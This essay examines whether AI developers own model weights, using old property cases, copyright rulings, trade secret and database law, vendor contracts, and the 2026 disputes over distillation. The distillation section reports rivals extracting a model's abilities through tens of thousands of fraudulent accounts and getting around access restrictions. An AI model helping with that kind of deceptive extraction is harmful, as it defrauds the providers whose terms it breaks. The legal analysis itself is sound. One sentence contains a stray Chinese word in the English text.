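The Michigan Supreme Court's *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871) concerned 158,000 barrel hoops. George Wetherbee had made them from trees he cut on land belonging to Green and others. He had bought the timber from Sumner, who used to own the land jointly with Green and had Green's permission to sell the timber. Wetherbee had also obtained a summary of the title from land agents that named Green and Sumner as the owners, but it was out of date because Sumner had since sold his share. The owners sued to recover the hoops.

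The hoops were worth nearly $700, and Wetherbee offered to prove that the standing trees had been worth only $25. The trial judge refused to hear his evidence, and the owners of the timber won. In *Wetherbee v. Green*, Cooley wrote for the higher court that the judge should have heard it. If Wetherbee had acted in good faith and changed the timber substantially, the hoops were his, and the owners could claim only damages for the loss of their timber. The court ordered a new trial, so it did not decide whether the trees had been worth $25 or whether Wetherbee owned the hoops.

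Cooley thought that how much each side contributed to a product's value was a better test of ownership than physical change. A man who turns another's corn into malt keeps the malt, although he has only doubled the corn's value. Cooley thought it would be absurd if an organ builder then lost an organ worth a thousand times as much as the wood in it because the wood was still recognisable. Making someone hand over $700 worth of hoops for using $25 worth of another's trees would, in his view, punish an honest mistake far too severely.

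Honest work does not by itself earn anything under this rule. Lexplug's *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* summarises a later Michigan case in which people had also cut another owner's timber by mistake. The change to the timber did not meet the test, and Cooley held that they were not even entitled to payment for their labour.

He left open what happens to someone who takes the materials deliberately. New York's highest court had considered this in *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850). Distillers had made whisky from corn belonging to a man named Wood, and they sued when Wood's creditors seized the whisky. The court held that if the distillers had known that the corn was Wood's and that they were violating his rights, the whisky was his too, however different it was from corn. Here too the court ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence of what the distillers knew.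 The New York Supreme Court, ruling earlier in the same dispute in *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1844), had quoted Pufendorf's opinion that a man who fraudulently puts a new shape on another's material gains no right to it.

The 1850 judgment gives a good reason for treating deliberate takers more harshly. If every transformation gave the maker title, a thief who smelted stolen iron ore would owe only the price of the ore and could keep the value of his work. He would do better than a cutler who unknowingly bought stolen iron and made knives from it, because the knives are still iron and the iron's owner could recover their full value.

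Under these rules, Goetze is right about a baker who knew the grain was stolen. But a baker who bought it from the thief in good faith would keep the cake and owe the farmer for the grain.

### Applying the rules to weights

A developer nearly always knows that a recent novel belongs to somebody, but it may honestly believe that it can train on the novel without permission. Wetherbee's mistake was partly similar, since he knew the trees had been other people's but thought he had the right to cut them. But he had paid for the timber and checked the title. A company that collects everything it can reach and asks its lawyers afterwards has taken less care. A company that downloads novels from a site it knows to be pirated is closer to the distillers. A company can also lose its good faith. If an author complains to it after the first model appears, and it trains a second model on the same book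 without looking into her complaint, it can no longer rely on its earlier ignorance.

Training transforms the data thoroughly. A file of weights is not a kind of novel, just as whisky is not a kind of corn. But image generators sometimes memorise a training picture and produce something close to a low-resolution copy of it. Goetze describes this as uncommon, and it would give the artist at most a claim about that picture.

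The result of Cooley's comparison of values depends on whether the court compares the developer with one owner of the data or with all of them. Wetherbee's trees had one set of owners. Suppose instead that a thousand people each lost $25 worth of timber, and that a workman turned it all into hoops worth $35,000. The hoops are worth 1,400 times as much as any one owner's timber, so on that comparison the workman should keep them. But they are worth only 1.4 times as much as all the timber together, which makes his case far weaker. Similarly, a single novel is insignificant next to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the训练 data as a whole is not, especially if paying for it would have been the model's largest cost, as one estimate suggests. Cooley's test is also hard to apply because it is difficult to divide the value of a thing that neither side could have produced alone.

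Justinian's test seems to favour the developer, because nobody can ordinarily turn a model's weights back into the books it was trained on. His rules also favour the developer because it supplied some of the materials itself, including the random numbers and any data of its own. This second advantage looks like a technicality, though, since a winemaker who adds a single grape to another man's harvest has also supplied some of the materials.

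### Materials that are not used up

All these rules deal with materials that are used up in making something new, as grapes are in making wine. The law has to give the wine to either the winemaker or the grower, and the other is left with neither wine nor grapes. A novelist whose book has gone into a training set still has her book, and can sell it or license it to somebody else. Under Lord Macfadyen's definition, specification must use up the materials, so training doesn't qualify.

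Reversibility is then no longer relevant. Justinian gave the silver cup to the owner of the silver because the silver was still there and still his. Deleting the developer's weights would return nothing to the novelist, because training never deprived her of her text. The usual remedy also fits badly. The owner of corn that was made into whisky can claim what the corn was worth when the distiller used it, but training doesn't use up a book, so the novelist has no corresponding loss. The nearest equivalent is probably the fee she could have charged for permission.

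This weakens the contributors' claim to the weights. Wood owned the whisky because it was his corn in another form, but training leaves the novel intact, so the weights are not the novel in another form. They are more like the essay based on secretly copied notes.

But the court's concern about deliberate takers still applies. If a company that knowingly violates authors' rights has to pay only the ordinary licence fee, it can take their work first and pay later, and it pays nothing to authors who never find out. That is a reason to make it give up its profits, or even delete the weights. A court could order either without deciding that the authors own the model.

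Defeating the authors' claim would still not give the developer everything it wants. If Wetherbee won his new trial, he could keep strangers away from his hoops because they were ordinary objects that only one person could use at a time. The rules of specification determine which of two people gets such an object. They give neither person a right over its pattern, so anyone else could have made hoops like Wetherbee's.

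## Does the law protect weights because labour went into them?

The rules of specification don't give anyone a right over a pattern, but other parts of the law sometimes do. Copyright covers the words of a novel wherever somebody prints them, patents cover inventions, and trade secret law covers some confidential information. The European Union also has a database right. A developer that wants to stop strangers from running a leaked copy of its weights would need a right of this kind.

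A legal right in weights would not prove Locke correct, because a legislature can create rights for reasons unrelated to labour. Locke could also be correct and the law mistaken. But if courts protected weights because people had worked on them, there would at least be a workable legal version of his idea. Some American courts applied such a version to copyright until the Supreme Court rejected it.

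### The telephone directory

For much of the twentieth century, some American courts gave copyright to people who had worked hard to collect facts, even if they arranged them in the most obvious way. Lawyers called this the "sweat of the brow" doctrine. The Supreme Court ended it in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published an alphabetical directory of its subscribers. Feist wanted to publish a directory for a larger area, and when Rural refused it a licence, Feist copied listings anyway, including four that Rural had made up to catch copiers.

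The Court still ruled unanimously for Feist. The US Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of authors, and the Court took an author to be someone who originates something. In its view, Rural had not originated the facts it reported, and putting names in alphabetical order took no creativity. "The primary objective of copyright is not to reward the labor of authors," Justice O'Connor wrote, but to promote the progress of science and the arts. She accepted that it may seem unfair for others to use a compiler's work without paying, but thought copyright was meant to allow this.

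The Court could accept that Rural had laboured and still deny that labour earned a copyright, so it did not need to decide whether that labour was somehow in the directory. This makes the decision closer to Waldron's second worry than to his first. A plain list of facts gets no copyright even if it took a year to compile, though a limerick written in a minute does. Proving how many people worked on its weights, or for how long, therefore does not help a developer claim copyright in them.

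### Who wrote the weights?

The developer would have to show creativity rather than labour, and Henderson and Lemley think the developer would usually fail. The U.S. Copyright Office will not register a work that a machine produced without creative input from a human author. A person must have had "creative control" over the work and must have "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office compares typing a prompt into an image generator with giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where the developer chooses the data and the method but the training process sets the weights.

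The example of the potter and her glaze seemed to resolve a similar complaint about the maker's right, but it is less useful here. Copyright protects only what people express, not everything they make, and it is hard to say what a developer expresses by the value of a single weight.

Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. American copyright does not cover any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights specify a calculation for a computer to carry out. A developer could object that ordinary software does this too. A word processor's ones and zeros are unreadable and exist to make a machine do something, but copying them wholesale infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley reply that those ones and zeros are mostly a mechanical translation of code that programmers wrote by hand, whereas weights do not translate anything that anyone wrote. That seems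 right, but it relies on authorship rather than function, so the lack of a human author probably weakens the developer's claim more than the functional nature of the weights does.

The developer might claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But after *Feist*, a compiler gets copyright only for creative choices about what to include and how to arrange it, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available on the internet is a creative choice. A developer that chose its data with more care might have a copyright in the selection, but the weights do not reproduce the selection. A developer could also train a model to memorise texts it owned and then claim that the weights contained copies of them. Henderson and Lemley think no developer would want to argue this in court, because authors who sue developers also claim that the weights contain copies of their books.

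The software that runs a model is easier to protect than the weights, but a stranger with the weights can run them with other software. The software's protection may also be weakening. If Claude writes most of a company's code, the Copyright Office's rule about machine-made works could apply to that code too, unless the engineers shape it enough to count as its authors.

Henderson and Lemley are predicting what courts would hold. In 2023 Meta sent copyright notices demanding the removal of unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and the people hosting them began contesting the notices.

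Patents do not fit weights well either. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, points out that a patent requires a new and non-obvious invention, which the inventor must disclose, while what a model learns builds up gradually through an opaque process. Patents also do not reward effort. Under American law, how someone made an invention does not affect whether it is patentable, so an invention that came from a lucky guess can qualify just as one that took ten years of laboratory work can.

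### Trade secrets and Locke

Trade secret law fits weights better. As McCabe explains, the information must have economic value because other people do not know it, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a well-guarded server seem to meet both conditions, though McCabe leaves open whether they qualify. Neither condition requires labour. A recipe discovered by accident can be a trade secret, and publishing a recipe ends that protection however long it took to perfect.

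Even so, the Supreme Court has cited Locke in a trade secrets case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing safety data on its pesticides, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress let the agency use such data when considering other companies' applications, and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, so the Court had to decide whether the data was property.

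In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, Justice Blackmun wrote that Monsanto's data was property to the extent that Missouri law protected it as a trade secret. He observed that people can sell trade secrets or put them in trust, and that a bankrupt's trade secrets pass to the trustee. He added that this fits a notion of property that includes the products of a person's "labour and invention", a phrase from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. After Blackstone, he cited chapter 5 of Locke's *Second Treatise*, which contains the mixing argument, with the signal "see generally".

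Quoting this passage would not help a developer much. Blackmun did not discuss mixing or the provisos, and he had other reasons for the conclusion he cited Locke to support. He also wrote that a trade secret is property only as far as its holder protects it from disclosure, and that telling it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential destroys the right. In Locke's argument, a farmer's right to her wheat does not depend on hiding it from the neighbours.

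The outcome is also hard to explain by labour. The Court held that Monsanto could have a claim for data it had marked as secret and submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the government promised confidentiality by statute, but not for data submitted earlier or later. Monsanto's scientists had presumably worked as hard in 1971 as in 1975, but in 1971 the government had not yet promised confidentiality.

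Trade secret law gives a developer some protection against people who never signed an agreement with it. A stranger who acquires leaked weights knowing they were stolen can be liable. But once copies have spread widely online, the weights are no longer secret, so this protection is weakest when the developer most needs it. Trade secret law also does not stop anyone from discovering the same information independently or working it out by studying a product they obtained honestly.

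Courts in trade secret cases look mainly at how the defendant behaved. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate anything. The work xAI's engineers had put into the secrets, however great, could not have shown that.

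### Europe's reward for investment

The European Union has a rule closer to the one that *Feist* rejected. A 1996 directive lets the maker of a database stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of it, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The database does not have to be creative. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* argues that this right could cover weights.

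The weights would have to be a database, a systematically arranged collection of independent items that people can access individually. The directive lists numbers as possible contents, and anyone with the file can look up a particular weight. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a topographical map can be a database, and that an item's value depends on its worth to anyone interested in it, not only to a typical user. The essay infers that weights could qualify because some people value them.

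But people value weights together, and an earlier decision of the same court required that the items keep their value when separated. Someone who cuts a church and its coordinates out of a map still knows where the church is. Weights seem to fail this test, because one weight out of billions gives no useful information by itself, and even in the model with a single weight, the number meant nothing without the equation.

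The developer's spending may also not be the kind of investment the law protects. In a case about a database of horse races, the court held that resources spent on finding and collecting existing material count as investment, but resources spent on creating the material do not. Training appears to create the weights. One of the essay's two replies is that training only finds them, because weights are numbers and numbers already exist. That reasoning would also imply that a novelist merely collected her words, since they were already in the dictionary, and nobody concludes that.

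The other reply is that weights represent information already present in the training data, which training gathers and structures. This is more plausible, but a developer may be reluctant to argue it, because it would have to tell a court that the valuable contents of its weights came from the data contributors. It could still deny having copied their books, since copyright does not protect the information in a book, but it would find it harder to say that its own staff had made the model what it is.

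The rule about existing material is almost the opposite of a maker's right. It favours a man who gathers acorns, which already exist, over a potter, who creates a pot. The rule also counts money, so a developer could rely on what it paid for computing, which Locke's argument did not allow. Only people and companies based in the EU can claim the right, so a company in Paris might have it when one in San Francisco that had done the same work did not.

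The right lasts fifteen years, but a substantial new investment in changing the contents can start a new term. A developer that kept retraining its model might therefore keep its protection for much longer, although it is unclear whether the retrained weights would be the same database or a new one.

### Control by contract

McCabe, a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, thinks that AI companies get exclusive control through contracts, which the focus on intellectual property overlooks. They seldom need to say that they own the weights.

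A typical contract describes the model as a service, so the customer buys access rather than a product. It gives the customer the "output", meaning the answers, and reserves to the vendor every right not expressly granted. The vendor owns improvements to the service, whoever caused them, and the customer may not use the answers to train a competing model. McCabe calls the result a "contractual derivative", because the vendor gets roughly the control that a copyright owner has over adaptations of a work, but for something that copyright deliberately leaves free.

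His example is a bank that licenses a fraud-detection model from a vendor. The bank supplies its own transactions, labels the fraudulent ones and checks the model's answers, and the model becomes much more accurate. Under the contract, all improvements belong to the vendor. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved model to the bank's competitors.

If labour determined who owned the improvements, the bank's staff would have at least as good a claim as the vendor's engineers. The contract gives all the improvements to the vendor regardless of who did the work. The vendor therefore owns what the bank's staff contributed, much as the master in Locke's example owns the turfs his servant cut, except that here the bank paid the vendor.

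McCabe wants courts to look harder at terms that give a vendor exclusive control over things copyright leaves unprotected, particularly if the customer could not see or value what it was giving up. He does not want them to strike down such contracts wholesale. He argues that even if a bank's lawyers can read a clause about improvements, nobody at the bank can measure how much its data improved the model, and that vendors who will negotiate over the price hardly ever negotiate over this. The argument is good, but it is weaker when the bank knew what the vendor would do and signed anyway because the price was low.

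Copyright law can also defeat these contracts, because federal law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley discuss the case of Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions and displaying them in search results, which reduced visits to Genius's site. Since Genius did not own the lyrics, it sued for breach of its terms of service. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Fans had done the work of transcribing the lyrics, and that work gave Genius no right to stop Google.

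Other courts are more willing to enforce contracts. Many follow a 1996 decision which held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, was not persuaded by this sort of reasoning when the social media company X tried to stop another firm from collecting X users' public posts. X had imposed its terms on hundreds of millions of people, and he thought it was trying to set up "its own private copyright system". A developer's terms might therefore be enforceable in some parts of the United States but not in others.

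### When a rival trains on the outputs

AI companies often complain about distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 false accounts had sent Claude some 16 million requests, according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on planned American legislation. At about the same time, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people at the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

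Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, alleging 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, Johnson (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own model, K3. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

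American companies also distill other companies' models. In April 2026, at a California court hearing in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that he admitted it had, to some extent. TechRound, citing The New York Times, reports that he said "partly" and remarked that "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies."

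Distillation is a good test of whether developers apply their own argument consistently. If training Claude on other people's books made its weights Anthropic's property, then training K3 on Claude's answers would make K3's weights Moonshot's. Anthropic could reply that its labour survives in K3 and gives it a claim to those weights, but novelists could then make the same argument about their labour in Claude. Henderson and Lemley see an "uncomfortable asymmetry" when a developer learns freely from the world's data but forbids others to learn from its model.

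To escape this, a developer has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. The obvious one, that its users accepted terms and most authors set none, is less helpful than it looks, because someone who breaks a contract may owe damages, but the breach does not give the other party ownership of what he produced. Henderson and Lemley also think that terms against competition are the ones courts are most likely to refuse to enforce. And some websites have terms against scraping, so a developer that ignored them has the same problem as Moonshot.

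Authors have a stronger property claim than AI companies do. A living novelist usually has a copyright in her novel. According to Henderson and Lemley, AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' answers, and OpenAI's consumer terms assign whatever rights it has in them to the user. A rival that trains on those answers may break a promise, but it is hardly using OpenAI's property. A developer that trains on a recent novel without permission is using someone else's property, whether or not the courts find that this infringes copyright.

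Secrecy does not separate the cases very well either. Weights are secret, but distillation uses only answers that the developer sells to the public, just as training on a published novel uses sentences that the novelist sold to the public. Distillation seems closer to buying a factory's product and studying it than to peering into the locked factory. Trade secret law generally allows that kind of study, but Henderson and Lemley find it unclear whether distillation qualifies in the traditional legal sense.

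Deception is a more promising ground for complaint. Opening 25,000 accounts under false names is wrong regardless of who owns the answers, just as it would be wrong to enter a cinema with forged tickets even if the film were out of copyright. A developer that objects only to fraud can therefore complain about Alibaba, if its accusation is true, and still defend its own training on pages that anybody may read. It cannot so easily defend taking books from pirate sites. It also has no such complaint against a rival that pays for an account in its own name and is open about what it is doing.

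Competition only partly distinguishes distillation from training on other people's work. A developer might say that a distilled model competes directly with the original, while a chatbot does not compete with a novel, but illustrators think that image generators compete with them. Competition is also not usually a wrong, as the example of the second baker in the village showed, and American courts are wary of people who use intellectual property to prevent it. In 1990 one court refused to enforce the copyright of a software company whose licence forbade customers to develop a competing product for 99 years.

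So a developer can consistently object to lies and perhaps to broken promises. But it can't consistently hold that training makes the weights the trainer's property when it trains on others' material, and the supplier's property when others train on its material.

### Bills against distillation

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether distillation is unlawful in itself. The main bill in Congress to address it, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would use sanctions and export controls against foreign companies. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese article on doubts about the bill, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection. 虎嗅网 had reported earlier in July that the whole House had passed it. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation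 in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

According to 何, critics of the bill complain that it relies too much on breaches of terms of service. Each company writes its own terms and can change them whenever it likes, so the government would be imposing sanctions for breaking private companies' rules. The critics would prefer the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. That would base the law on deception, the difference that holds up best in the comparison with authors. Sanctions might ruin Moonshot's business, but they would not transfer ownership of K3's weights to Anthropic.

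A second, bipartisan bill would have a federal agency write guidance on distillation. One of its sponsors told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The sponsor is again arguing from incentives, and the same argument applies to novelists.

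## What have courts decided about models trained on protected works?

Developers want laws against distillation to stop rivals from learning from their models. The people whose work developers trained on have relied mostly on copyright. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that authors, news outlets, music labels and others have filed dozens of suits against technology companies. The plaintiffs mostly ask judges to decide whether a developer may copy a work to train on it. That is a different question from who owns the weights, but the answers affect what a developer may do with its model and what a court might order it to give up.

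### Headnotes and a rival search engine

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training concerned legal summaries. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, publishes court opinions with headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Nobody has a copyright in the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that took a lawyer's question in plain English and returned passages from about ten million opinions.

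To train its model, Ross needed questions paired with good and bad answers. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a question and several passages from opinions, which the contractor labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So Ross was using both the words of Westlaw's editors and their judgement about which passage mattered.

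In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes, revising parts of his 2023 opinion to do so. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed that the headnotes were protected and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

On the first point, Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to deserve copyright. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's answer that an editor had to decide which point a headnote would cover, which facts to include, and how to state the point briefly and accurately. The court found that these decisions showed the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. Bibas had compared the editor to a sculptor who chooses which marble to cut away. Both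 courts relied on the editors' choices. The editors' labour alone did not entitle them to copyright, just as the telephone company's labour had not in *Feist*.

The court left open whether a headnote that copied an opinion word for word would be protected. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody can hold a copyright in any of them, because that would amount to owning the idea. The objection is reasonable, since Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to the opinion's language and there may be few accurate ways to summarise a rule in a sentence or two.

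### Why Ross's use was not fair

American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

Ross pointed out that it used the headnotes in training but showed its users only public opinions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court accepted that training might be a slightly different use, but then asked what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The court therefore called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

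Ross relied on earlier cases in which courts had allowed wholesale copying. Courts let Google scan whole libraries because its search tool served a different purpose from reading and could send people to buy the books. Some software companies could copy code because they had no other way to make their programs work with another company's. But Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, and it could have written its questions from the free opinions. It used the headnotes because that was easier, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

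The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Ross argued that it had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had taken more than it needed. The effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building a substitute and some law firms had already switched.

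The law professor Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, finds it puzzling that Bibas, in the district court, thought the use was not transformative while accepting that Ross's output did not reproduce the headnotes. The criticism is fair if "transformative" describes what happens to the material, since a headnote that has become a slight adjustment to some weights has changed almost completely. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) note that many lawyers had been waiting to see whether storing what a model learns as numerical weights would make training transformative, and that Bibas looked mainly at Ross's purpose of competing with Westlaw.

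Under the old rules about wine and barrel hoops, such a thorough change would have helped Ross. In copyright, it did not help much.

### A case that was not about chatbots

Ross's search engine only returned existing passages, so it was not generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves notes this in the opinion and calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than novels, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

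Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect to argue about how far the reasoning extends. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, that the reasoning threatens those defendants. How far it extends probably depends on the defendant. A company that trains on a newspaper's articles and sells summaries of the news is in a position quite like Ross's, unlike one that trains on a novel and sells help with spreadsheets, though most general-purpose models do both sorts of thing.

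### Two rulings about books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training the generative models in their cases was fair use, though for quite different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites to keep in a central library. Judge William Alsup, who had refused to enforce X's "private copyright system", considered each use separately. He held that training was highly transformative and fair, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair, but that keeping the pirated library was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. Alsup thought their complaint about competition was no better than a complaint that teaching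 schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors who had sued over its Llama models. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because one person with a model can quickly produce countless competing works. In his view, training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because those works could damage the market for the originals. But these authors had offered no useful evidence of such damage, so they lost. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision covers only the facts before the judge.

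Anthropic then settled the claim over the pirated library for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement was approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy Claude.

Chhabria, like Goetze, is less concerned about the learning than about how the trained model could affect other people's livelihoods. His argument seems to fit fair use better than Alsup's, because market effect is one of the four fair use factors. But it makes the lawfulness of training depend on how well the model sells, or at least on how well the books it generates would sell, and a developer can hardly know that when it starts training.

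*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), a survey for The Rio Times, reports that American courts had not settled the general question by 5 November. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". The court refused on 2 December, and Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). The Supreme Court takes few of the cases brought to it. Unless it takes this one, the Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, but not those in California, where many AI companies face trial.

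### Do the weights contain copies?

All three American cases concerned copies that a company made while developing a model. If the finished weights also contain copies of protected works, the developer copies those works again every time it duplicates the weights, and so does anyone who downloads them. A ruling that training was fair use would not necessarily cover these later copies.

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce all of it, or a long stretch of it, nearly word for word. This is most likely with texts that appear many times in the training data, such as famous speeches and popular songs. Memorisation is a matter of degree. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 at every step of a 50-token passage, it will produce the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 0.9 it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 less than once in a quadrillion. The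 first model has memorised the passage and the last has not, but there is no obvious threshold between them.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report on training that whether copying a model's weights also copies a work depends on how much of the work's protected material the model has retained, and that the amount must be substantial. Two European courts reached apparently opposite results in November 2025.

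In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole, and that users were responsible for the outputs they prompted. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that the models contained the lyrics, even though they were there only as probabilities spread over many weights. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this permission does not cover lasting copies inside a model.

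In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photograph agency sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had brought it into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it held that a model which has never stored the photographs isn't a copy of them, and so can't be an infringing copy.

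The two courts had different evidence. GEMA could show that the models output the lyrics, whereas Getty did not claim that its photographs were stored in the weights. The courts might have agreed if they had seen the same evidence. Neither held that a model copies everything it has learned from. Both were courts of first instance. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

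Memorisation helps data contributors in a way the mixing argument could not, because part of what they made can literally be in the weights, even though their labour cannot. A lyric, for example, is a sequence of words, and a file of numbers can store words, as an ordinary text file does. But this helps only with works the model has memorised, and it gives contributors no claim to the rest of the weights. Similarly, a poet whose poem is printed without permission may be able to stop the magazine from selling that issue, but she does not own its other pages.

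### Losing the case and keeping the model

Copyright cases are mostly about liability, meaning whether somebody broke a rule and what they owe for it. Ownership is a separate matter. If a printer uses his own paper to print a thousand copies of a novel without permission, he owes the novelist money, but he owns the books until a court takes them away, and anyone who steals them from him still commits theft. Similarly, a developer that owes damages to authors may keep whatever rights it had in its weights, including the right to complain if somebody breaks in and takes them.

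Winning a copyright case does not make a developer the owner of its model's weights either. Alsup's ruling gives Anthropic a defence against the authors who sued it, but no right to stop a stranger from using a leaked copy of the weights.

American copyright law withholds copyright from any part of a new work that uses somebody else's material unlawfully. In 1982 Timothy Anderson wrote a proposal for a fourth *Rocky* film without asking permission to use the characters. He later sued Sylvester Stallone, claiming that the film had used his proposal. A federal judge held in *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989) that Anderson had no copyright in the proposal. If weights can be copyrighted at all, a developer that trained unlawfully might lose some or all of the copyright in its weights for the same reason.

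The decision against Anderson is close to Locke's rule that labour gives no property right in things that already have an owner. Anderson did the writing, but he used other people's characters. The decision prevented him from using copyright to stop others from using his pages, but it did not make Stallone their author.

### What a court can take away

Courts usually remedy infringement by awarding money. In the United States, the owner of a registered work can ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For half a million books, the total could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. That range helps explain why Anthropic settled a case even though it had won the argument about training.

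A court can also order a company to stop infringing. American judges don't do this automatically, because the Supreme Court held in 2006 that they must first consider whether money would be enough and how an order would affect both sides and the public. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics. A developer can try to obey such an order by filtering its model's answers, but if the infringing copy is in the weights, filtering won't remove it. Since developers usually can't tell which weights came from which text, removing a song reliably may mean retraining the model without it.

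The most drastic remedy American judges can order is the destruction of infringing copies and of equipment for making more of them. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked the court to have every model that incorporated its articles destroyed, rather than given to the newspaper.

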